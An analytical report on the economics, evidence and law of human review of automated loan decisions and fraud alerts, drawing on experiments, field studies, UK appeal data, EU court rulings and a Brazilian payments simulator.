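| Applicants whom the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Without advice, the bankers did no better than chance, and advice did not improve their results. If they had always followed the generic AI, they would have earned about 20 points per loan instead of 10. The true gap may be smaller, because the team trained the models on the same 528 people and kept no separate group for testing. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, acknowledges that this could make the models look more dependable than they are.

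The bankers trusted the AI less than the HR staff did. They rated their reliance on it about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale, and they also found it harder to understand, less fair and less accurate. But these answers are weak evidence of behaviour, because people who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations.

The main results on discrimination combine the two professions. Without AI advice, participants slightly favoured women and Germans. The generic AI's recommendations strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. With its advice, male participants came to favour men, and participants as a group chose Italian applicants less often. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German participants who used it still favoured Germans. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI advice as without it.

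These results may not apply to a review of a real decline. The participants had to pick one of two strangers using six characteristics, and they could not phone anyone or ask for a payslip. Repayment in the trust game also depended on a player's generosity, whereas real borrowers often default because they run out of money. The experiment is better evidence about second-guessing a score, since that was all the participants could do, and experienced bankers added nothing at that task.

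### Human underwriters against software

Real loans give a similar result when people and software do the same job. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) analyses a randomised experiment at a large car lender, in which either a human underwriter or an algorithm handled each application. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The 2020 working paper by Jansen and colleagues reports that 140,000 applications were randomly assigned and that the algorithm also charged higher interest rates, so part of the extra profit came from those rates and part from better borrowers.

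People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans. Their results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for the usual practice of giving software the easy cases and people the hard ones. A person can help when a case is hard because a fact is missing, since they can go and find it. But when a case is hard because many known facts conflict, software is better at weighing them.

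Incentives explain some of the difference. *Rise of the Machines* reports a wider gap at points in the underwriting process where an employee's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. In discussion slides on an earlier version, Indarte (2021) says that people did worst where they had the most to gain from strategic manipulation. In car lending, for example, an underwriter who wants to win a deal from a competing lender can offer too low a rate.

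This experiment compared people with software across ordinary applications, so it does not show what happens when a person re-examines applications the software has refused. Lenders that let employees change a model's recommendation provide better evidence on that.

### Discretion on top of a model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran such a test with 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses on credit. These suppliers used Credit2B, a service whose machine-learning model recommends a credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit if they had private information. Staff at the other half saw the recommendation as before, and their employers' controls restricted how far they could depart from it.

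The suppliers with the slider used their own judgement more, and their deviations from the model grew 18% more than the other group's. Over the next three months, their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the other group's customers. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor any social media presence. Discretion made no measurable difference for public companies or for private firms with a social media account.

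Discretion increased credit risk where several suppliers competed for the same customer. Those suppliers also gained more orders afterwards, so some may have accepted the extra risk on purpose. A model trained only to predict late payment leaves out future sales, so it would score such a decision as a mistake.

The experiment involved trade suppliers, who deal with their customers month after month and may visit their premises, while a reviewer at an online lender meets an applicant once, if at all. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board, which she and her co-authors disclose. Still, the experiment suggests that a reviewer of consumer loans might be useful for applicants about whom the data contain very little. A person with a thin credit file and a folder of bank statements is in some ways like a firm without public accounts.

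The field evidence closest to the review of declines comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of an online lender to small businesses in Zhejiang province, China. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model made every credit decision. Regulators then capped interest rates, and the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to make up for the risk. The model refused so many applications that the business stopped growing, so the lender hired loan officers to make the final decisions. An officer reads the model's report, meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and then decides.

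The researchers examined about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusal for 61% of them. On average, the officers lent more than the model suggested (about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000), charged a lower rate (14.5% instead of 18.2%) and gave borrowers eight more months to repay.

For each loan, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the model's terms. The officers' changes reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was almost zero, and the officers improved on the model in 52% of cases. The average was negative because a few bad decisions were very expensive. After the researchers trimmed the most extreme values, the worst decision cost 27% of the amount lent, while the best added 11%.

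The officers did better when they used soft information. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a discussant's slides on the study, points out that earlier research usually had to infer its use from indirect signs, such as the distance between lender and borrower. Chen and colleagues could read the officers' comments. Officers added more value when their comments were longer or mentioned the borrower's suppliers and customers, support from relatives, the background to a lawsuit, or a recommendation from someone they knew. One officer noted that a food manufacturer's son was willing to help pay the interest. Soft information was also more valuable when the officer overruled a refusal than when the officer and the model both approved the loan.

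The study doesn't directly show whether overturning the model's declines is profitable. For a loan that the model recommended refusing, the researchers estimated what the lender would have earned by making it on the model's suggested terms. The comparison therefore tests the officers' changes to the size, price and length of loans more than their decision to approve them. It also covers only approved loans, so it leaves out the losses officers avoided by turning away bad borrowers and the profits they missed by turning away good ones.

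### Agreeing too easily and disagreeing too easily

A reviewer can fail by trusting the software too much or too little. Automation bias lowers s in the formula, because the reviewer goes along with refusals she should have overturned. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice better than their own judgement, and it raises f in a review of refusals.

People defer to software for several reasons. They may think it is more accurate than they are, or feel that responsibility has passed to whoever approved the system. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which people did not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, much as people may feel less responsible when they follow orders. Deference also takes less work. A reviewer who agrees with a refusal can close the case, but one who disagrees usually has to explain why, and she is on record as having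 approved the loan if it goes bad.

Gaudeul and colleagues found algorithm aversion and not automation bias, but this is only partly reassuring. Their participants had to choose somebody every time, so they had no existing decision to confirm, whereas a reviewer of declines starts with a refusal already on the screen. A reviewer may also read less carefully after seeing 200 sensible refusals in a week, but participants made only 12 choices each, too few to show whether that happens.

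The same reviewer can also defer to the software in some cases and override it in others. Gaudeul and colleagues describe earlier work in which police officers followed an AI's advice only when it matched their intuition. Such a reviewer adds little information, because she accepts the conclusions she would have reached anyway and overrules the rest on a hunch.

Lenders often try to solve this by showing reviewers an explanation of the score, but the evidence for doing so is discouraging. Participants in the European experiment saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, yet chose no better than people without any software. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds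 of practice. The article called for the Act to require randomised trials of human oversight for each high-risk use, and to keep a system off the market if reviewers could not prevent its biases. An explanation of a low score also doesn't show the reviewer whether the income figure behind it is true.

Asking reviewers to be sceptical may work better. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment, published as *The Power of Disagreement*, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. This need not conflict with the European result. Scepticism can raise s without raising f if it makes an officer check a payslip, but it raises both if it only makes her trust her instincts.

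### What extra minutes buy

More time per case should help a reviewer catch more mistakes and make fewer of her own. How much it helps is largely unknown, and neither the European experiment nor the Chinese study varied the time per case. The next table therefore uses invented values for s and f. It also assumes that half of the reviewed applicants would have repaid, as might happen if the lender selected its referrals well. The table shows the lender's gain per review on the loan used so far and on one three times as large.

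| Handling time | Good borrowers approved (s) | Bad borrowers approved (f) | Gain if a good loan earns $200 | Gain if a good loan earns $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20% | 5% | −$20 | −$54 |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 3% | +$20 | +$96 |
| 60 minutes | 80% | 1% | +$2 | +$147 |

Each extra minute of review costs the lender about $1.18, so it is worth adding only if it improves the decision by more than that. The best length of a review therefore grows with the size of the loan. Extending a review from 15 minutes to an hour costs $53 and improves the decision by $35 on the smaller loan and $104 on the larger one.

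A lender that counts only rescued borrowers could wrongly conclude from the same figures that faster reviewers are more productive. A reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each case sees 20 applicants an hour and rescues two good borrowers, while one who spends 15 minutes sees four and rescues 1.2. But the faster reviewer also approves a bad borrower every two hours, and the loss on that loan exceeds the profit on the four good loans she approves in that time. The slower reviewer approves a bad borrower about once in 17 hours.

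A cheaper way to review quickly is to confirm every refusal. Then s and f are both zero, and the lender loses only the cost of the reviewer's time, which is $3.53 for three minutes. In the first example, where 5% of declined applicants would have repaid, a conscientious 15-minute review loses $53. A lender that must offer reviews of such cases therefore saves money if its staff rubber-stamp them. Reviewers will probably start doing this without being told to if the lender gives them three minutes per case and criticises them for every overturned refusal that ends in default.

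### Tired officers and difficult files

The Chinese study offers some evidence that a heavy workload worsens judgement. Chen and colleagues used two periods as signs of fatigue, the busiest hours for applications and the half-hour before dinner. Officers who made decisions at those times contributed less to profit, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the amount lent. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate as their work piled up over the day.

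These effects are small, and fatigue may not explain all of them. For example, different kinds of borrowers might apply at busy times. But if busy hours make officers' decisions worse, the harm depends on how a lender staffs its team. Reviewers who spend 95% of their time on cases work at close to peak load all day, so the lender may lose part of what it saves on salaries to bad decisions.

Difficult files reduced an officer's contribution more than tiredness did. It fell by about 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points of the amount lent when the borrower also had loans from other lenders or when the officer had little experience of the borrower's industry. This fits the result from car lending, where people fell furthest behind the algorithm on complex loans. It also suggests that a lender might gain more from matching files to reviewers who know that type of borrower than from longer lunch breaks,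 although matching splits the team into smaller groups with separate queues, which lengthens waits.

Pressure to approve loans also reduced the officers' contribution. They did worse late on Fridays, when a weekly target was nearly due, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse when they had a personal connection with the borrower or with the employee who had brought in the application. In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting the default rate on an officer's earlier loans in performance reviews. After that, soft information helped more and most of the conflicts of interest did less damage, but complexity and fatigue hurt more. The researchers think the policy made the job more mentally demanding. If they are right, a lender that makes reviewers answer for the quality of their decisions should also give them more time.

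### Overrides and discrimination

A model can be tested for fairness because it applies the same formula to everyone, though the formula may still be unfair. Reviewers can treat two people with the same file differently, even when each decision looks reasonable. Suppose that software declines 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and that the same number in each group would have repaid. If reviewers overturn 4% of the men's refusals and 2% of the women's, 400 men and 200 women get loans. Someone who tested only the software would find no difference between the groups.

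The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and national origin, whether an employee or software makes the decision. A lender that adds human review to protect applicants from a biased model can therefore create a second source of illegal discrimination. The slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite several earlier studies in which automated lending reduced discrimination, presumably because it left employees fewer chances to act on their own preferences.

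The European experiment gives some idea of how large this risk is among bank staff. When the bankers chose without software, they did not discriminate measurably by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income, although Germans tended to name Germans and Italians to name Italians when asked which applicants they preferred. A lender should therefore not assume that its reviewers are prejudiced. In follow-up interviews, a small group of 13 participants generally put their employer's interests before their own views of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Reviewers like these are unlikely to object if their employer's usual practice disadvantages a group.

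Reviewers can also produce unequal results without preferring any group. The soft information that helped the Chinese loan officers included help from relatives and recommendations from acquaintances. A recent immigrant may have neither, even if she is just as likely to repay as an applicant with a prosperous family and friends who already bank with the lender. Chen and colleagues found that referrals from an officer's acquaintances improved decisions, while personal connections between officer and borrower made them worse, so a lender can hardly tell a useful recommendation from favouritism by who made it.

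Review on request also favours applicants who ask for it and put their case well. A reviewer can easily follow an accountant who encloses three labelled documents, but has little time in a 15-minute review to work out what someone with the same income means by two angry lines written in her third language.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that lenders give staff clear guidance on when to override, have them justify their overrides, and test both the software and the final decisions for bias. The justification is most useful if it records a fact. If a reviewer writes "Severance agreement seen, pension starts in ten months", a colleague can check that against the documents and apply the same reason to the next person in the same position. "Made a good impression" may describe a real skill, but nobody else can check it, and the lender can't tell whether the same applicant would have made that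 impression with a different accent.

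## How many applicants ask for review, and what happens when they do

The staffing example assumed that 2% of declined applicants would ask for a review. If the true share is 20%, the lender needs about 24 reviewers instead of 2.4. Public figures for consumer loans are scarce. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's costs and benefits, lists handling people's requests among the costs but does not estimate their number. The EU's new right for borrowers is only a few weeks old, so early figures would be a poor guide to a normal year. Small businesses in the UK have been able to appeal for much longer, and there are figures on what happened to their appeals.

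### What happened when British businesses could appeal

In April 2011, the UK's largest banks began letting businesses with a turnover of up to £25 million appeal against lending decisions. Barclays' *The Appeals Process FAQs* explains that another experienced lender at the same bank reviews the application, and that the banks' trade association appointed an outside reviewer, Russel Griggs, to check that each bank did this properly.

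In *Leave to appeal*, Griggs (2013) counts 2,177 appeals in the first year and says the banks overturned 39.5% of the decisions. He counts a decision as overturned if the two sides reached an agreement that satisfied both, even if the business did not get exactly what it had asked for. City AM's *Banks deemed open to lending*, which seems to cover the same year, reports that 2% of rejected firms appealed. That implies roughly 109,000 rejections, of which fewer than 1% were overturned on appeal. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) quotes a total value of £10 million for the decisions overturned in the first year, or about £11,600 each, which is within the range of ordinary consumer loans.

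Appeals became more common as more businesses heard about the scheme. City AM's *Small firms win appeals* reports that firms made 3,518 appeals in the third year, about 60% more than in the first, and that a third of those firms got credit. The overturn rate then fell to 20.8% over part of 2014, according to City AM's *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned*, but was back up to 28.7% in the year to March 2017. Firms had made almost 19,500 appeals by then, and the trade magazine MPA puts the overturn rate for all six years at 31.4%.

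Griggs attributed much of the fall to banks that had added a referral step and now looked at doubtful applications again before declining them. Rubber-stamping could also lower the overturn rate, and Griggs's team tried to rule it out by reading all the files in the first year and a sample later. *Loosening the purse strings* (Nicholson, 2014), an interview with Griggs, reports that the team had not found a single decision it disagreed with. Complete agreement is a little surprising because credit decisions involve a good deal of judgement, and the auditors may have been checking the procedure more than the judgement.

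Several banks had also tracked the loans they made after an appeal. Griggs told the committee that at most of these banks the loans defaulted about as often as any others, though some banks disagreed. He gave no figures and would not name the banks. Jesse Norman, a member of the committee, asked how the banks could be adding value if the businesses they turned down did as well as the ones they accepted. But the comparison covers only the few rejected businesses that appealed and won, so it suggests the second lenders chose well but doesn't show how the other 99% of rejected businesses would have done.

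Banks and auditors also looked at businesses that had not appealed. Griggs said that well below 5% of them could have done so and concluded that few businesses were missing out, which may be too optimistic. Of every 1,000 businesses rejected in the first year, 20 appealed and about eight won. If even 2% of the other 980 had a good case, about 20 businesses deserved a different decision but did not appeal.

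### What makes an applicant ask

These rates may not hold for consumers. A business owner usually has accounts, often has an accountant, and may know someone at the bank. A consumer refused €5,000 in credit online has fewer documents to offer and can try another website. However, EU lenders must now tell declined consumers about their right to a review, whereas Griggs complained that banks did too little to promote the British scheme.

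An applicant has good reason to ask if

chance of success × what the loan is worth to her > trouble of asking

A loan's value to an applicant is the difference between getting it and using her next best option. Suppose the loan would save her €300 in overdraft interest and a review has a 30% chance of success. Asking for review is then worth €90, enough to justify an hour spent finding bank statements. If she only wanted to pay for shoes in instalments, the benefit might be €5. With the same chance of success, asking would be worth €1.50, so she would probably not bother. A lender that offers both products could see very different request rates for them.

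Whether an applicant asks for review depends more on her own guess at her chances than on the true figure. Griggs said in the interview that many people told him the bank would never change its mind. Applicants also have to know that there is a decision to contest. According to the ICO's assessment, people often do not know when a firm has made an automated decision about them, and unclear routes to challenge one can stop them from trying. The lender controls much of this, since it can put a "request a review" button at the top of the refusal email or describe the procedure far down in an attachment. Because most reviews of clear declines lose money, it has a commercial reason to choose the less visible option.

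Having another lender to try reduces requests for review only if that lender might decide differently. If the refusal was due to a false entry at a credit bureau, other lenders that use the same bureau may refuse the applicant too. Shopping around can also make things worse. Griggs told the committee about a bank employee whose application for car finance failed because the car company had contacted six agencies within half an hour, which made the employee look desperate for credit.

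Complaints to an ombudsman are weaker evidence of the request rate, because they come from people who persisted after the bank had answered. In New Zealand, the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Annual report summary 2020-2021* appears to list 385 cases about declined requests for a product or service and 328 about poorly explained decisions. These counts can't be converted into a rate without the number of refusals, but they suggest that people complain about poorly explained decisions nearly as often as about refusals.

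### One request from start to finish

Griggs also told the committee about a woman who ran a good business but could not get a loan. She had moved in with her boyfriend and dropped off the electoral register, which lowered her credit score. The bank's employee took some time to find out why she had failed. Once the woman knew the reason, she fixed the problem and the bank lent her the money.

The applicant requests a review through a link in the refusal email. Software can record the date, find her application, acknowledge the request and merge it with any duplicate. It should not reject requests that look hopeless, because the applicant would then get a second automated refusal instead of a review. A lender may want a time limit so that the information in the file is still current. Lombard, which lends to businesses, allows 30 days (*Appeal a decision*).

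The lender then has to check that the request comes from the applicant, since an impostor could use a review to learn about her income and debts. If she is logged in to the account she applied from, software can usually confirm her identity. If a lender asks everyone for a new copy of their passport, some honest applicants will give up on the review.

Next, software retrieves the data, the score, the model version and the rules that led to the refusal. The lender must have stored these at the time of the decision. If it reruns the score on current data, it may explain a different result from the one the applicant is contesting. Software can also draft the explanation, which she should get before she sends in any evidence. Otherwise, she might collect payslips when the problem is her address.

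She replies with proof that she has registered at her new address. Griggs said in the interview that more than 90% of successful appeals succeeded because the applicant provided better information. Griggs also wrote in *SME remedies* (2016), a letter to the UK's competition authority, that many owners of small firms enter the wrong figures because they are unsure what counts as revenue or net profit. Software can read the new document, compare it with the form, point out a missing page and recalculate the score.

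If the new score is above the cut-off, the lender could let the software approve the loan, which saves a reviewer's time. If the score is still too low, a reviewer has to examine the case and decide. The lender has to verify the new evidence in both cases, or applicants will soon learn that they can get a loan by editing a payslip.

Reviewers will often need to ask for more information. In the British scheme, the second lender did so nine times out of ten, so most files had to be handled at least twice. If returning to a file adds five minutes, a 15-minute review takes 19.5 minutes on average, and the lender needs 3.1 reviewers instead of 2.4 for the same 12,000 requests. A lender could avoid some of this extra work by having software request standard documents in advance.

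The last step is replying to the applicant. Software can put the reviewer's notes into clear language and translate them. If it writes the letter from the original reason codes instead, the applicant can't tell whether anyone read her evidence, and the reviewer has less reason to read it.

### What the lender has to explain

The EU's leading judgment on explanations of automated decisions, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose from a mobile operator's refusal to give a customer a phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused the customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, the bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing,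 which was inconsistent with the refusal.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the bureau had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided the bureau had already complied. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the bureau to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The bureau would also have had to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

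The Court of Justice ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

For the woman with the 15% risk, such an explanation might be that her risk would have been below 12% if her monthly debt payments had been €150 lower. Software can easily find this out by recalculating the score with different figures. The explanation covers only facts that the model uses, so the German customer would not have learned from it that he should mention his severance agreement. But if the bank had told him that ten months of income would have changed the result, he would probably have thought of the agreement himself.

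Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The judges held that a firm making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. When the judgment came in February 2025, more than five years after her first victory, the Vienna court still had to apply it to her case.

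### Fines for poor answers

Data protection authorities have fined lenders for failing to explain automated refusals. Hamburg's authority fined an unnamed financial company €492,000, according to HmbBfDI's press release *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing, and the company did not answer properly when they asked why. The company accepted the fine, which was considerably lower because it had since worked hard to improve its procedure. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 in a similar case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*.

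An authority can also order a firm to stop automated scoring. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* describes a case in which an energy supplier rejected someone because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for that person in August 2024. Thirteen months later, the Austrian authority found the automated scoring unlawful, restricted it immediately and ordered both companies to disclose how it worked.

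At the example lender's cost of $17.65 per review, and ignoring exchange rates, the Hamburg fine would pay for about 28,000 reviews, or more than two years' worth. A lender that expected such a fine would save money by answering applicants properly. But the fines in Hamburg and Berlin were for poor explanations, which an authority can recognise from the letter alone, and not for careless reviews, which are harder to detect.

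### If 20% of declined applicants ask

The table shows how the needs of the lender in the worked example change with the request rate. It uses the same assumptions as before, including 600,000 declines a year.

| Share of declined applicants who ask | Requests a year | Reviewers at 15 minutes | Reviewers at 60 minutes | Yearly cost at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 1.2 | 4.7 | $106,000 |
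| 2% | 12,000 | 2.4 | 9.4 | $212,000 |
| 5% | 30,000 | 5.9 | 23.5 | $529,000 |
| 20% | 120,000 | 23.5 | 94.1 | $2,118,000 |

Even at a 20% request rate, the lender needs far fewer than the 118 reviewers needed to review every decline. A sudden rise in requests is the bigger danger. Suppose the lender employs three reviewers, who can complete at most 1,500 reviews a month between them, and requests jump from 1,000 a month to 10,000. The lender could not train new reviewers in time, so if the three take requests in order, anyone who asks after about the fifth day waits more than a month. Anyone who asks after about the sixteenth day waits more than three months, which is longer than the GDPR allows even with an extension.

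The extra reviews would also achieve less. If the lender in the worked example matched the British scheme's first-year results, 12,000 requests would produce about 4,800 loans, at a cost of $44 each in reviewers' time. Another 108,000 requests would come from people who would not otherwise have asked. If 5% of them had a good case, which is more than Griggs found, their reviews would produce 5,400 more loans at about $353 each. That is almost exactly what Upstart earns on a typical loan before overheads, which leaves nothing to cover defaults. The overall overturn rate would fall from 40% to 8.5%, even if the reviewers were just as careful. The lender would do better if the new requests came mainly from people with a good case, which depends heavily on who or what decides to send them.

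### Requests written by software

A tenfold rise is unlikely if each applicant has to find the form and write a letter. Software could remove most of that effort, and South Korea has tried this with a different kind of request. Borrowers there have a right to ask for a lower interest rate when their finances improve. Since 26 February 2026, they can consent once and have a financial data company make the request for them repeatedly. Asia Business Daily's *One-Time Consent, Automatic Application* reports that 114 companies and institutions were due to take part in the first half of the year, and that a lender that refuses must give specific reasons.

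Requests to banks rose 77% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, according to Financial News' *Requests for Bank Rate Cuts Jump 77% in First Half* (2026), which attributes the rise to the new service. The service was available for only about four months of that half. It may not explain the whole increase, because interest rates had recently begun to rise, as Jeong notes in *"I Saved 1.44 Million Won in Loan Interest" Thanks to AI* (2026), and this gave borrowers another reason to ask. If requests to the lender in the worked example rose by 77%, it would need about four reviewers instead of 2.4.

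These requests for lower rates come from people who already have a loan, so they are not evidence that declined applicants would ask for review in large numbers. A borrower can ask again every time her income rises, while a declined applicant usually has only one refusal to contest. The bank also knows the borrower's repayment record and can often answer her by recalculating a score. A human review takes up staff time, however easy it was to request.

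Financial News' *Annual Interest Savings of 9.3 Million Won* (2026) describes one of the Korean services, Banksalad's AI agent, which applies when it detects an improvement in a customer's credit score or rating rather than at random. The company says the number of customers using the agent more than doubled between March and July. A similar agent for declined applicants could search their bank data for income that the lender had missed and request review only if it found some. Reviewers would then get more cases with a good chance of success, with the evidence already attached.

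An agent that charged a fee for every request would have less reason to be selective. It could contest every refusal with a fluent letter containing no new facts, and the reviewer would have to read the whole letter to discover that. The lender probably could not dismiss such letters as excessive under the GDPR just because the same program wrote them, since each applicant would have asked only once. But the lender could ask for evidence in a standard form, use software to check the documents, and give the reviewer a list of what had changed since the first decision. A letter with no new facts would then take a few minutes to review, although the reviewer would still have to consider whether the original refusal was right.

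## Reviewing fraud alerts against a deadline

Under the GDPR, a lender has a month to answer an applicant who asks for a review. A Brazilian bank that suspects fraud in a customer's instant payment has 30 or 60 minutes to review it, and a bank in the euro area has a few seconds. Fraud is also much rarer than default. A borderline loan applicant may have a 12% risk of default, but only a tiny share of payments are fraudulent, so almost every payment an analyst examines is honest.

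### Why most alerts are false

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 payments is fraudulent. A bank's fraud model catches 90% of the frauds and also flags 0.5% of the honest payments. Among a million payments, that gives

100 frauds × 90% = 90 correct alerts

999,900 honest payments × 0.5% ≈ 5,000 false alerts

The analysts receive about 56 false alerts for each fraud the model catches, even though it flags only 0.5% of honest payments. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. On the artificial bank account applications in the DeCCaF and FiFAR tests, of which about 1.1% were fraudulent, the same model would raise only one false alert for every two frauds it caught.

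Fraud may be even rarer among payments than in the example. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. According to the central bank data it uses, banks accepted fraud claims on 0.0056% of Pix payments in 2025, or about 1 in 18,000. This figure leaves out frauds that victims never reported and claims that banks rejected.

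Because fraud is rare, the analyst's own mistakes also matter more. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that an analyst refuses 3% of honest payments and stops between 50% and 85% of frauds, depending on the type, which averages about 61% for their mix of frauds. In the example, analysts with these rates would stop 55 of the 90 frauds and refuse 150 honest payments, or nearly three for every fraud stopped.

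At six minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts from a million payments takes about 509 hours. A bank that handles that many payments a day would need about 146 analysts working the same hours as the reviewers in the staffing example. If it raised the model's threshold so that only 0.1% of honest payments and, say, 70% of frauds were flagged, about 31 analysts could do the work. They would see 14 false alerts for each fraud flagged, but 30 frauds per million payments would go through unexamined instead of 10.

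### Who still has the money

Fraud in a loan application is easier to review because the lender has not paid out any money yet. It can phone the applicant, ask for a second document and hold the application over a weekend. A fraudster gains nothing from the delay, though an honest applicant may lose patience and borrow elsewhere. Lenders can therefore treat these alerts much like other referrals, even though some laws treat fraud checks differently from credit scores, as the AI Act does in its list of high-risk systems.

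An instant payment reaches the recipient's account within seconds. Pix handles about 5.9 billion payments a month, and the sending bank cannot reverse them. A victim can ask her bank to report the fraud to the recipient's bank, which blocks whatever is left in the account and returns it after an investigation. In 2025, this procedure returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims.

Fraudsters move stolen money through other people's accounts, known as mule accounts. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case from the central bank's training material in which four such accounts received money from five victims and forwarded it within two to four minutes. R$863,000 passed through four layers of accounts in under five hours. A fraud report takes one to three minutes to travel from one bank to another, and many victims do not notice the fraud for days. In the simulator, about a third of victims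 report after a median of 20 minutes and the rest after a median of five days.

The analyst may also have little evidence to go on. An unfamiliar phone can reveal that a thief has taken over an account, but a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to send the money uses her own phone and password. The researchers therefore assume that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of scams in which the fraudster manipulates the victim.

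### When alerts expire

In PixSim, software gives each payment a risk score, then lets it through, blocks it or holds it for an analyst. The hold lasts up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment settles. Analysts take alerts in order of arrival, and the standard team of six is busy about 80% of the time.

The researchers assumed a median handling time of six minutes because they found no public source for it. They also assumed the analysts' accuracy, so all their staffing results depend on these two guesses. Many of the other inputs come from central bank data, and the simulator reproduces the 2025 recovery rate to within one percentage point.

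The cheapest improvement in the study was to change the analysts' shifts. With the same number of analysts on duty at all hours, 52% of alerts expired under one of the rules tested. Scheduling the same total hours to match when alerts arrive reduced that to 2%, and reduced the share of victims' money lost from about 27% to 12%.

Unlike a credit team, fraud analysts cannot clear an evening backlog overnight. With the researchers' spread of handling times, an alert takes about 7.2 minutes on average, so six analysts can review 50 an hour. Suppose 65 an hour arrive in the early evening. After an hour and 40 minutes, 25 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour before anyone opens it. From then on, about 15 alerts expire every hour. At three in the morning the same six people may have almost nothing to do, but the payments behind the expired alerts have already settled.

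Staffing one desk around the clock is expensive for a small bank. A year has 8,760 hours, so it takes about six employees who are each on duty for 1,500 hours.

### A smaller team needs a different rule

Zeimarani and colleagues also compared rules for choosing which payments to hold. The table shows the share of victims' money that was lost for good with the full team and with half the team.

| Rule | Six analysts | Three analysts |
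|---|---|---|
| Let every payment through | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Hold payments with high scores, up to an hourly limit | 40.8% | 52.7% |
| Fixed rule: hold high scores and block the very highest without review | 12.1% | 32.0% |
| Queue-aware rule: hold fewer payments as the queue grows | 22.1% | 31.4% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule worked much better than the queue-aware one, partly because automatic blocks took no analyst time. With three analysts, that advantage disappeared. The fixed rule kept sending alerts that nobody could review, and 77% of them expired, compared with 12% under the queue-aware rule. A first set of runs suggested that the queue-aware rule was better with four analysts, but ten further runs did not confirm this.

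The totals in the table also assume that every bank in Brazil uses the same rule, so if one bank misses a fraud, another can stop the money when the mule account tries to forward it. A bank acting alone should look only at what it stops when the victim first pays. With six analysts, the fixed rule stopped slightly more of that money than the queue-aware rule (57% against 52%), but with three it stopped much less (24% against 40%). A short-staffed bank therefore has a stronger reason to use a queue-aware rule than the table suggests. The result also supports the approach of Saketos and colleagues, who count the extra waiting a referral causes as one of its disadvantages.

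The simulated losses are probably too low. The simulated mule accounts do little except receive and forward money, which may make them easier to spot than real ones. When the researchers made the fraud model much worse, 57% of the money was lost under the fixed rule, even with a full team. They found no public figure for how well banks' real models perform.

### How long a bank may hold a payment

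The time available for review depends on payment law. In Brazil, Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* allows a bank 30 minutes to authorise a suspicious payment between 8:00 and 20:00 on business days, and 60 minutes at any other time. The bank must tell the customer that it suspects fraud and let her cancel the payment while it investigates. If a scam victim is already having doubts, that message may be as effective as the analyst's review at stopping the payment.

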